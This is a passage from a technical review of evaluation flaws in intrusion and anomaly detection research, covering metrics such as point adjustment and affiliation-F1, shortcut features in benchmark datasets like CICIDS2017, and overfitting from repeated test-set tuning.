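Kim and colleagues' result pushed researchers towards other metrics, but point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it as one of three "widely adopted" metrics, with a warning that it can overestimate performance. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which tests detectors on SWaT, WADI and a power-plant dataset, explicitly leaves it out. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 and found little adoption of new metrics. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, so a quirk of one dataset combined with one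 metric could decide a result.

Even without the adjustment, long attacks can dominate the score. Suppose a test has one attack of 910 points and nine attacks of 10 points each. A detector that catches only the long attack has 91% recall over points but has found one attack in ten. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial systems, notes that many models react only once an attack has begun to affect the system significantly. The missed early points then lower F1, even if the alarm is still useful. The study also argues that counting each detected attack as a single positive does not fully remove the bias from attack duration.

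### The replacement metrics

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, a stricter version of point adjustment that credits the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K% of its points. With K at 20, the random detector in the example almost never reaches that threshold, and its F1 stays at 0.07. But a detector that flags 25% of points at random reaches it nine times out of ten and then has an F1 of 0.47, so PA%K only partly solves the problem when attacks make up a tenth of the data. It works much better when attacks are rare, because the random flags then fall mostly on benign points.

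Other replacements change how the score treats time. Range-based F1 compares whole intervals instead of single points. Affiliation-F1 gives credit for flags that are close to an anomaly in time. Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022), in *Volume Under the Surface*, extended ROC-AUC and PR-AUC to anomalies that span an interval, and combined the results over a range of settings to get VUS-ROC and VUS-PR. They found their measures significantly more robust than earlier ones.

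Much of the evidence for these metrics came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, independently tested twelve metrics on 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, a general collection of time series. Each series has one anomaly, which typically covers 0.34% of the points. For each series, Lyu generated 41 sets of scores without any information about where the anomaly was. Ten sets were independent random numbers, ten were random walks (lines that wander in small random steps), ten had a single random spike, ten had regular spikes and one was constant.

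Lyu then measured the share of series on which the best of N such attempts reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The table gives the results.

| Metric | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 | Median score of one random attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| Range-based ROC-AUC | 5% | 27% | 64% | 0.62 |
| ROC-AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
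| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| PR-AUC | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

With a single attempt, the new metrics improve on point adjustment. But machine learning researchers often try several random seeds and report the best result, which undoes much of that improvement for affiliation-F1 and the ROC-based metrics. This inflates scores in the same way as choosing the best of many noisy candidates, except that here none of the candidates has any skill. At 41 attempts, affiliation-F1 was worse than point-adjusted F1, which random detectors could win on about 76% of series.

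Affiliation-F1 is vulnerable because it tolerates flags far from the anomaly. On a typical series, a detector whose flags miss the anomaly by four times the anomaly's length still gets at least 98% of the best real score. A random attempt therefore starts at about 0.68 and needs little luck to score higher.

If the six real detectors were poor, 90% of their best score would be easy to reach, so Lyu checked their scores on the series where the best random attempt succeeded under affiliation-F1 and the ROC-based metrics. The best real detectors typically scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on those series, so stronger detectors could not have raised that threshold much.

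The choice of metric also matters when every detector is genuine. Lyu's metrics ranked the six genuine detectors in broadly similar orders, but on 84% of series they did not all rank the same detector first. Six detectors are too few to measure this precisely. Still, choosing the metric after seeing the results gives a researcher another way to influence which detector ranks first.

### Why ROC scores inflate and precision-recall scores mostly do not

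A detector without skill has an average ROC-AUC of 0.5. How much a single attempt differs from 0.5 depends on how the random scores are generated. If each of 100 attack points gets an independent random score, high and low scores largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of ROC-AUC is about 0.03 and the best of 41 attempts reaches only about 0.56.

A random walk behaves differently because neighbouring points have similar scores. If the walk is high when the attack occurs, all 100 attack points score highly. ROC-AUC therefore depends on where the walk is at that one time, which is a matter of chance, and can land almost anywhere between 0 and 1. As a rough estimate, one walk in ten exceeds 0.9. Ten of Lyu's 41 attempts were random walks, so at least one would exceed 0.9 on about 65% of series, close to the 60% that Lyu found. Lyu also reports that random walks were the most effective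 attempts against the ROC-based metrics.

A random walk with the same luck scores close to zero on PR-AUC when attacks are rare. Suppose a series has 30,000 points, 100 of them from an attack, and a random walk scores the attack points just below the top tenth of benign points. ROC-AUC is 0.9, but PR-AUC is only about 0.02, because 2,990 benign points score above every attack point. To reach a PR-AUC of 0.5, roughly what the best real detectors managed on a typical series, the random walk could score no more than about 40 benign points above the attack, which would happen perhaps once in 750 attempts.

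This protection weakens as attacks become more common, because a random detector's PR-AUC is roughly the share of attack points. When Lyu repeated the test on NAB, where anomalies typically cover 10% of the points, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded on 25% of series under VUS-PR and 35% under range-based F1. Factors other than prevalence also mattered. On SMD, where the real detectors did especially well, random attempts rarely succeeded under affiliation-F1 or any of the ROC-based metrics.

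Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI. Kim and colleagues' unadjusted scores imply that attacks cover about 12% of SWaT's test points and 6% of WADI's. Those shares are closer to NAB's than to the UCR series', so a good PR-AUC on SWaT is less reassuring than the main results suggest.

### Adding base rates and costs

Precision-recall scores account for the false alarms that ROC-AUC obscures, but they describe the detector only at the test's base rate. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, therefore suggest plotting recall against precision for several plausible base rates. One of their examples, a detector from a 1998 evaluation organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.028% at one threshold. Attacks made up 0.0065% of events in that evaluation, so precision was 14%. It would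 be 61% if attacks were ten times as common and 1.6% if they were ten times rarer. Both projections assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on a new network, which is often doubtful.

Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, wanted a single number that would include the base rate without anyone having to guess costs. They started from entropy, which measures uncertainty. Let X record whether an event is an attack, with entropy

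H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let Y record whether the detector raises an alarm, and let H(X|Y) be the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Intrusion detection capability is the share of the uncertainty that the detector removes:

C_ID = (H(X) − H(X|Y)) / H(X)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags nothing, flags everything or flags at random has an expected score of 0, because its output carries no information about attacks. The measure therefore passes the check that accuracy, recall and point-adjusted F1 fail, although the best of many random attempts on a small test would still score slightly above 0.

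C_ID also corrects a weakness of precision. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors on a network where one event in 100,000 is an attack. The first misses 1% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The second misses 30% and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The second has higher precision (0.7% against 0.5%), but the first has a higher C_ID (0.49 against 0.34). False alarms still strongly affect C_ID. When the false-positive and miss rates are both 10%, cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises C_ID from 0.14 to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

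Cárdenas and colleagues proved that C_ID contains implicit costs, although Gu and colleagues call it objective because it needs no cost estimates. Maximising C_ID is the same as minimising an expected cost, where the cost of each outcome is −log₂ of the probability of the event's true state, given whether there was an alarm. For the 1998 detector at its best threshold, catching an attack instead of missing it is worth about 59 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. Nobody chose that ratio, and it changes with the base rate. If attacks were ten times as common, the ratio for the same detector at the same threshold would be about 8. A defender whose losses from a missed attack had not changed would have no reason to accept the new ratio.

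Stating the costs openly makes the choice visible. Suppose a missed attack event costs k times as much as a false alarm, and correct verdicts cost nothing. The daily costs on the example network, measured in false alarms, are then:

| Detector | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Never alerts | 20k |
| 99% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | about 1,000 + 0.2k |
| Flags everything | 999,980 |

The real detector is better than silence only if k is above about 50, and better than flagging everything only if k is below about 5 million. Silence won at the start because scoring by accuracy is equivalent to setting k at 1. Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that a defender for whom silence is best should not use the detector as things stand, and should either find a better one or change the conditions, for example by hiring more analysts.

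Gu and colleagues criticise an earlier version of expected cost because it gives every detector the same value when k is very small or very large. In that version, the defender may ignore alarms or respond to everything if that lowers the expected cost. Equal values therefore mean that the alarms would not change a sensible defender's response. But they are useless for ranking detectors if k was guessed wrongly.

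Their objection that k is hard to estimate is more serious. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes modelling the costs of resources, labour and attacks in dollars. An organisation can estimate analysts' pay fairly well, but the damage from an attack it has never suffered is much harder to price.

Gu and colleagues also doubt that the ratio is constant, since the relative harm of a false alarm changes with the number of false alarms. The tenth false alarm of the day may take an analyst a minute, while the thousandth may mean that nobody reads the next real alert. A fixed alert budget accounts for this crudely by treating false alarms as harmless up to the limit and unacceptable beyond it. Defenders then need to know how many alerts their analysts can read, which is far easier to measure than the harm from a missed attack.

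## Benchmark datasets that reward shortcuts

Even under a sound scoring rule, a detector can achieve high recall and precision by relying on shortcuts, which are features that separate attack from benign data in one dataset but have no lasting link to attacks. For example, if researchers launched every attack from one laboratory machine, the detector can flag that machine's address. A test set drawn from the same recording contains the same shortcuts, so the score stays high.

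### From DARPA to CICIDS2017

For the DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999, a laboratory simulated the traffic of a military network and attacked it. KDD Cup 99, a dataset made for a data-mining contest, turned recordings from this programme into a table of connections with ready-made features. Roughly three quarters of its records were duplicates, so a classifier could do well by recognising the same few floods and scans. NSL-KDD removed the duplicates in 2009 but kept the old simulated traffic. It nevertheless became the usual choice, and D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) point out in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* that this kept KDD Cup 99 in use for well over a decade. Flood, Engelen and colleagues left both datasets out of their review, *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, because researchers have long known that the DARPA recordings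 are faulty.

The University of New Brunswick, which had published NSL-KDD, later built its own testbeds. Its CICIDS2017 dataset has 2.8 million flows with about 80 features each, and its attacks include password guessing, denial of service, port scans and a botnet. A larger successor, CICIDS2018, followed a year later. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) reports that in these datasets, the software that turned packets into flows split some connections wrongly, and some flows had the wrong label. In 2022 another team reprocessed the raw packets to fix both problems, and published the corrected CICIDS2017 as CNS-IDS2017. It still contains the same attacks, launched from the same machines on the same timetable.

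### How a shortcut forms

Most of the steps that create a shortcut are reasonable ways to run a laboratory:

1. The team gives each machine a fixed role. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited a recent dataset of 3.6 million flows from internet-connected devices. Leaving aside man-in-the-middle attacks, one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows.
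2. The team runs each attack with a standard tool against a fixed target. In CICIDS2017, every denial-of-service tool requested the same default web page. Flood and colleagues found that 97% of the server's replies came to within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that no benign flow had.
3. The team schedules attacks one after another. In Roy and Minu's dataset, each type of attack has a period to itself.
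4. A script labels the flows. It typically marks a flow as an attack if the attacking machine was involved and the time falls within the attack's period, so address and time nearly determine the label.
5. A researcher splits the flows at random. Flows from one run of one tool end up in both the training and the test set.

A decision tree trained on such data may learn to flag any flow whose reply is between 11,479 and 11,711 bytes long. On CICIDS2017, this rule alone would catch about 97% of the denial-of-service flows with no false alarms. It would catch none of them if the attacker ran the same attack but requested a page twice as large.

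Roy and Minu measured how much timestamps raise a detector's scores. They held out whole capture files for testing, so no recording appeared in both the training and test sets. With 55 features describing traffic behaviour, a boosted-tree model scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign traffic) of 92.6%. Adding six timestamps raised this to 99.3%, and raised recall on ARP spoofing, a man-in-the-middle attack, from 36% to 99.5%. Holding out whole files did not prevent these increases, because other files from the same attack came from the same period.

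The average varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 8 points without timestamps, so the figure for ARP spoofing is more reliable. The effect of timestamps also depended on the type of model. Trees can divide time into separate windows, but a linear classifier can only treat traffic as more or less suspicious the later it arrives, and it gained nothing. A neural network got worse, falling from 92.6% to 84.1%.

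Nonlinear models could detect some attacks without shortcuts. Using only behavioural features, they caught over 99.8% of the floods, network scans and database attacks. They caught none of the DNS beaconing, in which malware hides its regular check-ins among ordinary address lookups, though they had caught 28% of it when given every feature except timestamps. Roy and Minu attribute that 28% to the models' use of the attacker's address, but their comparison also removed ports and application fields, so the address may not be the whole explanation.

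### The destination port as a detector

Most researchers know to remove addresses, but many keep the destination port, which indicates the service a connection is for, such as 22 for remote logins or 443 for encrypted web traffic. D'hooge and colleagues trained a small random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on the port alone. They used equal numbers of attack and benign samples, so guessing would be right half the time, and repeated each run ten times.

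| Dataset | Accuracy from the port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CICIDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| NSL-KDD, random split | 90.0% |
| CICIDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| NSL-KDD, supplied split | 75.4% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX 2012 | 66.3% |

NSL-KDD has no port column, so they used its "service" column, which carries the same information.

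The differences come from how each laboratory simulated its users. The only attacks in CIDDS-002 are port scans, which touch many ports, while its simulated users visit only a few. In ISCX 2012, the flooding attacks and the simulated browsing both went to web ports, so the port did little to distinguish them. NSL-KDD's supplied test set includes attacks on other services, which lowered the port model's score by about 15 points.

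The port alone would make a poor detector. On CICIDS2017 it caught 99.1% of attack flows but also flagged about 15% of the benign flows left after balancing. On the example network with a million events a day, that rate would produce about 154,000 false alarms a day. Still, the experiment shows that a model with access to the port can reach about 92% accuracy on a balanced version of CICIDS2017 without learning anything else. D’hooge and colleagues list many published models that had access, though the experiment doesn't prove that published detectors rely on the port.

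Researchers who keep the port as a feature argue that some attacks are tied to a service. D'hooge and colleagues see some merit in this argument, but no way for a dataset to make good use of it. The port carries no information if attack and benign traffic use each port in equal proportion, and otherwise it reveals the label. An unusual port can be a useful signal on a live network, but the services chosen for a testbed don't show which ports are unusual elsewhere.

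Grouping ports into coarse ranges does not solve the problem. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) tested this and reports that its models still collapsed on two other industrial datasets. The port range that its decision tree relied on most was 96 times as common in the training attacks as in one of these datasets and 435 times as common as in the other.

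### Six measures of poor design

Ports, addresses and timestamps are the shortcuts people know to look for. Flood and colleagues looked for others by examining the raw packets for more than 65 attack classes in seven widely cited datasets. They describe six recurring faults and give a rough measure for each.

| Fault | Measure | An extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | Average similarity of random pairs of flows within clusters of an attack class (1 means identical) | 0.99 for port scans in CICIDS2017 |
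| Traffic collapse, where an attack fails and leaves near-identical flows | Largest share of pairs in any cluster with a similarity above 0.95 | 1.0 for backdoors in ToN-IoT, launched against closed ports |
| Highly dependent features | Best F1 that a random forest reaches with a single feature | 1.0 for the Hulk flooding tool in CICIDS2017 |
| Wrong labels | Share of attack flows for which at least half of the four nearest neighbours have another label | 0.81 for infiltration in CICIDS2017 |
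| Unclear ground truth | Share of attack flows sent to ports of background services such as DNS | 0.98 for the "Generic" class of UNSW-NB15 |
| Artificial diversity, where network faults make identical attacks look different | Share of packets sent again after a loss | Over 34% in Bot-IoT, against a usual maximum of about 3% |

A single feature often separated an attack class from other traffic almost perfectly, though that feature usually had little to do with how the attack works. In CICIDS2018, the amount of data a sender is initially willing to receive identified Hulk traffic with a near-perfect F1, but a classifier using the same feature in CICIDS2017 misclassified every Hulk flow.

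The measures suggest where to inspect a dataset but do not prove that it is faulty. Real flooding attacks are repetitive too, and the background-port rule wrongly flagged about 20% of the traffic in CTU-13, the dataset that Flood and colleagues set aside to test their method. For comparison, they applied the four measures that are not specific to networks to twelve general anomaly-detection datasets, most of them from real measurements. The intrusion datasets triggered warnings about three times as often.

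### Four published results, re-examined

Flood and colleagues then chose four published methods and asked how far each result depended on the data.

LUCID is a neural network that detects flooding attacks from 100 values, ten for each of a flow's first ten packets. On CICIDS2017 it had an F1 of 0.997. A random forest with three features (two byte totals and the duration) had the same F1. Most of the remaining errors were connections that had never been completed, and without these connections the random forest was perfect. LUCID may well be better on varied traffic, but CICIDS2017 can't be used to show that. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) found that LUCID's F1 on another dataset fell from 94.89% to below 50% when the researchers altered or removed its shortcut features.

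AJSMA disguises attack traffic by using a detector's gradients to decide what to change. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value, a packet counter whose starting value differs between operating systems, separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues converted attack flows to another protocol, as the original study's rules allowed, and copied the benign time-to-live values. This fooled every model they tried. AJSMA fooled the neural networks whose gradients it used, but the same disguises fooled other networks only 79% of the time and decision trees 17% of the time. If a disguise as crude as Flood and colleagues' always works, the dataset can't be used to rank better ones.

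The third method adapts a detector to a new attack type from 100 examples. On UNSW-NB15 its accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary neural network. But the "new" type overlapped with those in training. Three combinations of packet counts that are common among the Exploits attacks also make up 40% of two other classes. When Flood and colleagues removed the overlapping samples and the suspicious features, the method's lead shrank from 6 points to 1.5, and an ordinary network trained for longer did slightly better than the method.

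The fourth, CADE, detects samples unlike anything in its training data. Its evaluation on CICIDS2018 left the timestamp among the features. Flood and colleagues repeated it with and without the timestamp, on both the original data and the corrected version, and obtained these F1 scores:

| Attack kept out of training | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
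|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk flooding | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They describe performance as severely degraded in every set-up but the original, but this is true only for password guessing. For the other two attacks, CADE does as well on corrected data without the timestamp as it did in the original set-up, so the timestamp seems to have made up for errors in the data.

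Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, that used the seven datasets. Only a few showed any sign that the researchers had examined raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the recorded attacks had failed. Similar problems occur in security research beyond network traffic. Arp and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten faults, including reliance on spurious correlations, and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real setting, and in 73%, training used information that would not be available in practice.

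### Easy data, wrong labels or a shortcut

A near-perfect score can have three different explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The attack may simply be easy to detect. A flood of thousands of connections a second looks unlike normal use on almost any network. In that case the score is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would handle harder attacks and gives no reason to prefer a complicated detector.

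A dataset's labels may be wrong in a way that a detector can learn. ToN-IoT labels DNS lookups as malicious, and these make up 55% of the functioning flows in its denial-of-service class. A detector that flags these lookups is scored as having detected an attack.

The detector may instead use a shortcut. Campos suspects this in CICIDS2018, where models recognised cross-site scripting surprisingly well even though the attack places malicious code in the content of a web request, which flow records don't include.

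Two experiments can distinguish these explanations if they are run in this order. The first corrects the labels and rescores the detector on the same split. The second repeats the attack but varies details that don't matter to the attack, such as the attacking machine, the web page's size and the connection speed.

| Explanation | After correcting the labels | After staging the attack differently |
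|---|---|---|
| Easy data | Little change | Score stays high |
| Wrong labels | Score changes | Hard to interpret until the labels are right |
| Shortcut | Little change | Score falls |

CADE's results show why the order matters. Removing the timestamp cut its F1 for infiltration from 1.00 to 0.05 on the original data, which looks like a clear shortcut, but made no difference on the corrected data. It would take the second experiment to tell whether infiltration is therefore easy to detect or CADE used another shortcut.

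Removing a suspicious feature takes less work than staging an attack again, but it gives weaker evidence. The feature may carry some real information, as a port can, and the model may replace it with another shortcut. When Roy and Minu removed all addresses, the boosted trees' macro-F1 fell only from 88.4% to 88.1%. It rose to 92.6% when they also removed ports and application fields, so those features had been making the model worse on unseen recordings.

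Flood and colleagues varied attacks in two ways. First, they slightly changed the byte counts of a web password-guessing attack in ISCX 2012. A random forest's perfect F1 fell quickly, even though an attacker can change those counts freely without changing the attack. Second, they generated new flooding traffic with 60 combinations of page size and bandwidth. This traffic scored 0.89 on a diversity measure where lower means more varied, compared with 0.98 for Hulk in CICIDS2017. Its collapse measure was 0.62, against 0.98 for Hulk.

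Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Campos first reproduced the usual result on CICIDS2017, an F1 of 0.997 with a random split. When Campos instead held out one attack campaign at a time (all the flows from one run of an attack) and trained on the rest, the best F1 fell to 0.596, with a recall of 0.47. On the corrected dataset, the same kind of test gave an F1 of 0.949 and a recall of 0.91, so the random split had probably inflated the original score by much less than 0.4.

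Faulty flows and labels may therefore explain much of the apparent failure to generalise. A random split can hide such faults, since the same mistakes appear in training and test data and a model can learn them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the correction also rebuilt the flows, and Campos kept only the successful attacks in the corrected data. The 0.949 score doesn't measure coverage, because the held-out campaigns came from the same testbed, and models that had to name the attack still struggled with the rare web attacks.

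Random splits don't inflate every score. In Roy and Minu's data, random splits raised the boosted trees' recall by 5 to 14 points when timestamps were absent. But false alarms rose too, and macro-F1 stayed the same or fell by up to 4 points.

### Moving a detector to another dataset

Testing on a second dataset changes many incidental conditions at once, so most shortcuts should stop working. Campos trained three types of model on CICIDS2017 and tested them on CICIDS2018, then did the reverse. Both datasets come from the same institute and contain similar attacks and the same features. F1 scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.78.

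Even the F1 of 0.78 is less impressive than it seems, because attacks make up 58% of the flows in Campos's version of CICIDS2018, so a detector that flags everything would get 0.73. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign flows not flagged, is easier to compare because flagging everything always gives 0.5. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 when trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, and the best in the other direction had 0.66. The models had clearly learned something that carried over, but far less than one would expect from the 0.997.

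A detector's score can fall on new data for reasons other than shortcuts. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) separates some of them. The study trained a random forest on CICIDS2018 to distinguish benign traffic from distributed flooding attacks, then tested it on two capture days from CIC-DDoS2019. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The model scored −0.04 on one day and −0.08 on the other because it classified nearly all traffic as benign.

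The researcher then recalibrated the model's probabilities, without retraining it, using a small labelled sample from the start of each day. On one day, a sample of 1%, or roughly 12,000 flows, raised the coefficient to 0.71. The model had already ranked attacks above benign traffic, but its threshold was in the wrong place. On the other day the coefficient never exceeded 0.26, because the ranking was poor. The recalibrated probabilities looked trustworthy on both days, so a defender who monitored only calibration would not have known on which day the model worked.

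Other differences between the datasets also contributed. CIC-DDoS2019 is about 97% attacks, and 36 of the 45 shared features had shifted severely. The two datasets name many identical features differently, so simply matching column names found only 24 of the 45. A comparison that overlooks this could mistake the effects of mismatched columns for a failure of the detector.

In the same study, macro-F1 over 15 classes within CICIDS2018 was about 0.8 with a random split and 0.02 when the models trained on the earlier days and were tested on the later ones. The score stayed near 0.8 when training included the earlier part of every attack class, so time alone did not cause the drop. The split by day left seven attack types out of training, and a classifier cannot correctly label a class it has never seen. It would score zero on those types even if it flagged them as other attacks, though the very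 low false-positive rate suggests that it mostly labelled them benign.

Studies that deliberately withhold attack types from training reach similar conclusions. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) tested three learned detectors for industrial systems this way and found them largely unable to detect the missing attacks. It concludes that they behaved more like signature-based detectors than anomaly detectors, despite promises to the contrary. Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested several classifiers on unseen attacks and describe near-perfect benchmark results as an "illusion of model efficacy".

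### A malware detector and an unseen toolchain

Shortcuts can also come from the benign data. As part of the study with the simulated company, Canale used 184,103 real Windows files to test models that decide whether a new program is malware. One was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and another was a boosted-tree model that reads structural features, such as those in the file's header.

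At first, both models were almost perfect. MalConv had a ROC-AUC of 0.999993 and caught 99.92% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even a simple count of how often each byte value occurs gave a ROC-AUC of 0.990, which suggests that the task was too easy.

Canale then kept the benign files from one toolchain out of training. A toolchain is the set of programs that turns source code into a finished file, and it leaves its own patterns in the file's bytes. The held-out files were built with Microsoft's compiler and included parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell.

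| Model | ROC-AUC, known toolchains | ROC-AUC, unseen toolchain | Recall, unseen toolchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (raw bytes) | 0.999993 | 0.958 | 0 at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Boosted trees (structural features) | 0.99999 | 0.9996 | 0.992 |

Despite a ROC-AUC of 0.958, MalConv gave 18% of benign files from the unseen toolchain a score above 0.999. To keep false positives down to 1%, the threshold had to be so high that no malware exceeded it. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv would flag 0.09% of benign files from known toolchains for closer inspection, and 29.9% of those from the unseen toolchain.

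MalConv had probably learned what the familiar toolchains produce and flagged other files as suspicious. Canale ruled out one other explanation, that MalConv missed important parts of long files, because a version that reads whole files did no better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.947. Models that use structural features held up in this test, but they can also learn shortcuts. On macOS, a model that reads headers had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 in validation. Its score fell to 0.54, close to guessing, once the malware no longer came in a file format that distinguished it from the benign programs.

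The simulated company could have had the same problem, so Canale audited it by trying to recognise attack events from one kind of information at a time. Identifiers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The layout of the records gave 0.61, timing gave 0.63 and the content of the events gave 0.72. Layout and timing still leaked some information, but content was the most informative, as it should be. Any dataset maker could run this check before publication.

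### What fixed datasets are still good for

The usual defence of these datasets is that researchers need shared data to compare detectors. Traffic changes constantly, and nobody can record the same traffic twice. Goldschmidt and Chudá accept that datasets go out of date but argue that fair comparisons require fixed data. By this reasoning, if every detector is tested on the same flawed data, the ranking may still be right even when the scores are too high.

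However, shortcuts do not help every detector equally. In Roy and Minu's experiment, boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network scored within 0.04 points of each other when they used only behavioural features. With timestamps added, they scored 99.3%, 97.4% and 84.1% respectively. A researcher who left the timestamps in would have concluded that boosted trees were clearly the best, but their advantage would vanish on another day's traffic.

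Results on public datasets have also been less comparable in practice than in principle. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that many datasets come without a fixed division into training and test data, so researchers make their own. The port model scored 75% or 90% on NSL-KDD depending on the split. Researchers who notice errors in a dataset often remove different subsets of them, and so end up with different datasets. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a position paper that examined several intrusion datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle, calls research in the field "almost entirely incomparable and irreproducible". That is a sweeping verdict from a few datasets, but results are clearly not comparable unless researchers use the same version, features and split.

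The criticised datasets still have several uses. Researchers can rerun a published method on the same file to check that the code reproduces the reported numbers. The datasets can also support research that doesn't depend on how attacks differ from benign traffic. For example, Flood and colleagues see little reason to doubt work that used CICIDS2017 to study hidden communication channels or to identify operating systems. The recordings also contain real attack traces, which researchers can inspect, relabel and mix into other traffic.

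A benchmark can also expose a weak detector. A detector that misses an easy flood in correctly labelled data has a problem, however well it scores elsewhere. If a new model cannot beat a random forest that uses three features, or only the port, the dataset provides no evidence that the model's added complexity helps.

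## Repeated tuning and public product tests

A dataset with correct labels and no shortcuts can still produce inflated scores if developers repeatedly test on it, even if they never train on the test data. They keep only the changes that raise the score, so after many rounds the design fits chance features of that dataset.

### How scores leak a test set

Repeated tuning on the same test data is a form of adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results from a dataset influence what the analyst tries on it next. The usual error margins assume that the developer finished the detector before seeing any test result.

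Suppose a test has 1,000 events, half of them attacks, and a website reports the accuracy of any list of verdicts. A competitor who never looks at the events submits 500 lists of random verdicts. The luckiest list will score about 55%, which is the familiar inflation from choosing among noisy candidates. But the competitor can also combine the lists, by reversing every list that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each event. Each list is now right on about 51.3% of the events, and the vote is right on about 71%. After k submissions on n events, the vote's expected accuracy is roughly

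Φ(0.8 √(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new events the vote would be right half the time.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), along with a defence for competition leaderboards. Their Ladder mechanism works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η.
2. A competitor submits a model, and the organiser computes its error on the hidden test set.
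3. If the error beats the best reported so far by more than η, the organiser reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best.

With a step of five percentage points, a random list would have to beat 50% by more than three standard deviations to change the reported score. The competitor can therefore no longer tell which lists were slightly better than average and cannot select them for the vote.

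The guarantee comes from counting. A competitor's next submission can depend only on the responses so far, and the reported error can improve at most 1/η times. That allows about (k/η)^(1/η) different histories of responses. The best of N models chosen without feedback typically overstates its performance by at most about √(ln N / n), so the total error, including the step itself, is roughly

η + √(ln(k/η) / (ηn))

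The two terms balance when η is about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the reported best score then stays within about that distance of the true value. With ordinary reporting, the error can grow as √(k/n). The Ladder can therefore handle far more submissions, because its error depends on their number only through the logarithm.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a related defence in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The method compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the test data, and reveals a noisy version of the test result only when the two disagree.

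The Ladder's guarantee covers only new events from the same source as the test, so it doesn't ensure that the test attacks resemble those a defender will face. It also holds only if developers learn nothing from the test except their score. A rule writer who can read the logs of a missed attack learns far more from them than from leaderboard scores.

### Little overfitting in image tests and Kaggle

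Reusing test sets has done much less damage in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and a gain of one point on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The newest models lost the least, although they came after the most rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if reuse had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

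Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition and uses a second part once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

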